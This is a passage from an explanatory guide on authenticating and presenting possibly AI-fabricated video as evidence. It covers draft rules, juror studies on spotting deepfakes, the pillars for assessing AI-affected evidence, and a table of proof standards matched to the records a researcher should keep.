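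The defence could say that Marsh made the video herself, or that it is genuine. Under the reasoning in Amyda, a bare suggestion of either shouldn't be enough to exclude the video. The draft Rule 901(c) would fit this dispute awkwardly, because the challenger would have to offer evidence that AI fabricated the item, which the prosecutor would already be alleging. The sensible question would be whether somebody fabricated the exhibit after 16 June, but the draft doesn't make this explicit.

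A party who calls a video fake also takes on the burden of proving it. Jenkins and colleagues mention Raffaella Spone, a Pennsylvania mother whom the authorities falsely accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading teammates, an allegation prosecutors later dropped. An accuser whose only evidence is a denial from the person in the video should describe the video as disputed, in a complaint and in court.

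Prejudice is harder to deal with because jurors have to watch a lie about someone and then disregard it. If both sides accept that the speech never took place, the judge can tell jurors this before they watch the video. The judge can also tell them that they may use it only as evidence of what the account posted. Federal judges can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. If nobody disputes what the video contained, a transcript or a few stills may be enough. With a sexual deepfake, lawyers should ask the judge to close that part of the hearing or seal the file.

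### What jurors make of online video

American rules leave the final decision on authenticity to ordinary people. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an argument that this depends on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't.

Experiments give reasons to doubt that people can reliably spot deepfakes. In a 2021 study by Köbis and colleagues, 210 people judged 16 short videos, half of them deepfakes. They were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they overestimated their own ability. Jenkins and colleagues, of the TRUE project at Swansea University, tested whether giving people feedback on their performance would reduce this overconfidence. Feedback did not make them more accurate. Confidence fell slightly in one of the groups that received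 it, but people also became more suspicious of the videos they saw next. Training jurors to look for flaws could therefore make them distrust genuine footage.

TRUE has also studied how jurors discuss a video that a stranger posted online. In September 2023 it staged and recorded a fictional criminal trial over an airstrike in Yemen. Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors trust* describes the main exhibit as a real Twitter video that Bellingcat had verified. The video seemed to show a second strike hitting as rescuers tried to free an injured person. The defence argued that jurors shouldn't rely on it because nobody knew who had filmed it and so nobody could question that person.

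The researchers showed the recorded trial to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. The jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witnesses, and deepfakes were not central to their discussions. They talked mostly about whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt. Many of their doubts about the video arose because the person who had made it was absent.

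This was a qualitative study of one case, and Jenkins and colleagues don't report the number of jurors or the verdicts. The jurors also heard from experts, and they took part before realistic AI video became common. The result is still useful to Marsh. She can't produce the maker of the official's video, but she can testify about how she captured it, so jurors have somebody to question.

Surveys outside the courtroom also suggest that denial alone has a limited effect against video. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals. Some participants then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. This won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched a video of it. The participants were judging politicians rather than deciding guilt. The experiments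 also predate today's video generators, so jurors in 2026 may be easier to persuade that a video is fake.

### Four pillars for AI-affected evidence

Rewald and colleagues have proposed eight "pillars" for people who assess evidence affected by AI, and have set out the four that adapt existing principles:

1. Auditability: a dated record of how people collected, processed, stored and opened the item. Marsh's log and her notes on the detector do this.
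2. Corroboration: support from varied sources, preferably not all digital.
3. Provenance: who created the item and where it came from. Judges in international courts prefer the creator to testify, which is rarely possible with an anonymous post, so Rewald and colleagues suggest relying more on signed records.
4. Prejudice: the undue influence that a realistic fake or a sophisticated tool can have on people who assess the item.

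The pillars are guidance rather than law. International criminal courts don't formally require corroboration, and Rewald and colleagues warn investigators not to ask for too much of it. If the Iowa prosecutors had refused to proceed without the device that recorded the abuse, they would have had no case.

But the New York decision shows that too little support can also lose a case. It makes sense to look for corroboration where the evidence is weakest. Marsh already has good evidence of what the account posted, so a fifth viewer would help much less than a payment record linking the suspect to the account.

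### How much proof each use requires

Courts rarely put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and they apply it to each element of an offence separately. Suppose jurors are 90% sure the defendant ran the account and, independently, 90% sure he meant to deceive voters. The chance that both are true is 81%. This shows why a prosecutor needs strong evidence on every element, although jurors don't do this calculation. The elements vary from law to law. In the New Hampshire body-camera case, for instance, the statute did not require proof that AI had altered the video.

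Marsh has to decide on the first day what to save, before she knows how far the case will go. The table shows what each stage adds to what she needs. The legal standards in it are typical, but they vary by country.

| Use | Level of proof | What the researcher should have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The database's own rules; often one source that supports the essential event | The post's address, date and account name, with a short capture report or a published article |
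| Regulator's complaint | Usually a credible allegation to open a case; more likely than not for a finding | Full-page image, times of posting and removal, complaint numbers, and the platform's replies |
| US search warrant | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Account number, exact times in UTC, and the reference for any preservation request |
| Civil claim | More likely than not | Evidentiary copy, hashes, custody log, the genuine source footage, and evidence of the victim's losses |
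| US defamation claim by a public official | As above, plus clear and convincing proof that the defendant knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the risk | Captions, replies, deleted drafts if available, and any warnings the poster received |
| ICC arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime | Earliest known upload, evidence of place and date, and material identifying the person |
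| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt on every element | All relevant items above, platform records linking a person to the account, evidence of intent, expert reports with their methods, and anything that might help the defence |
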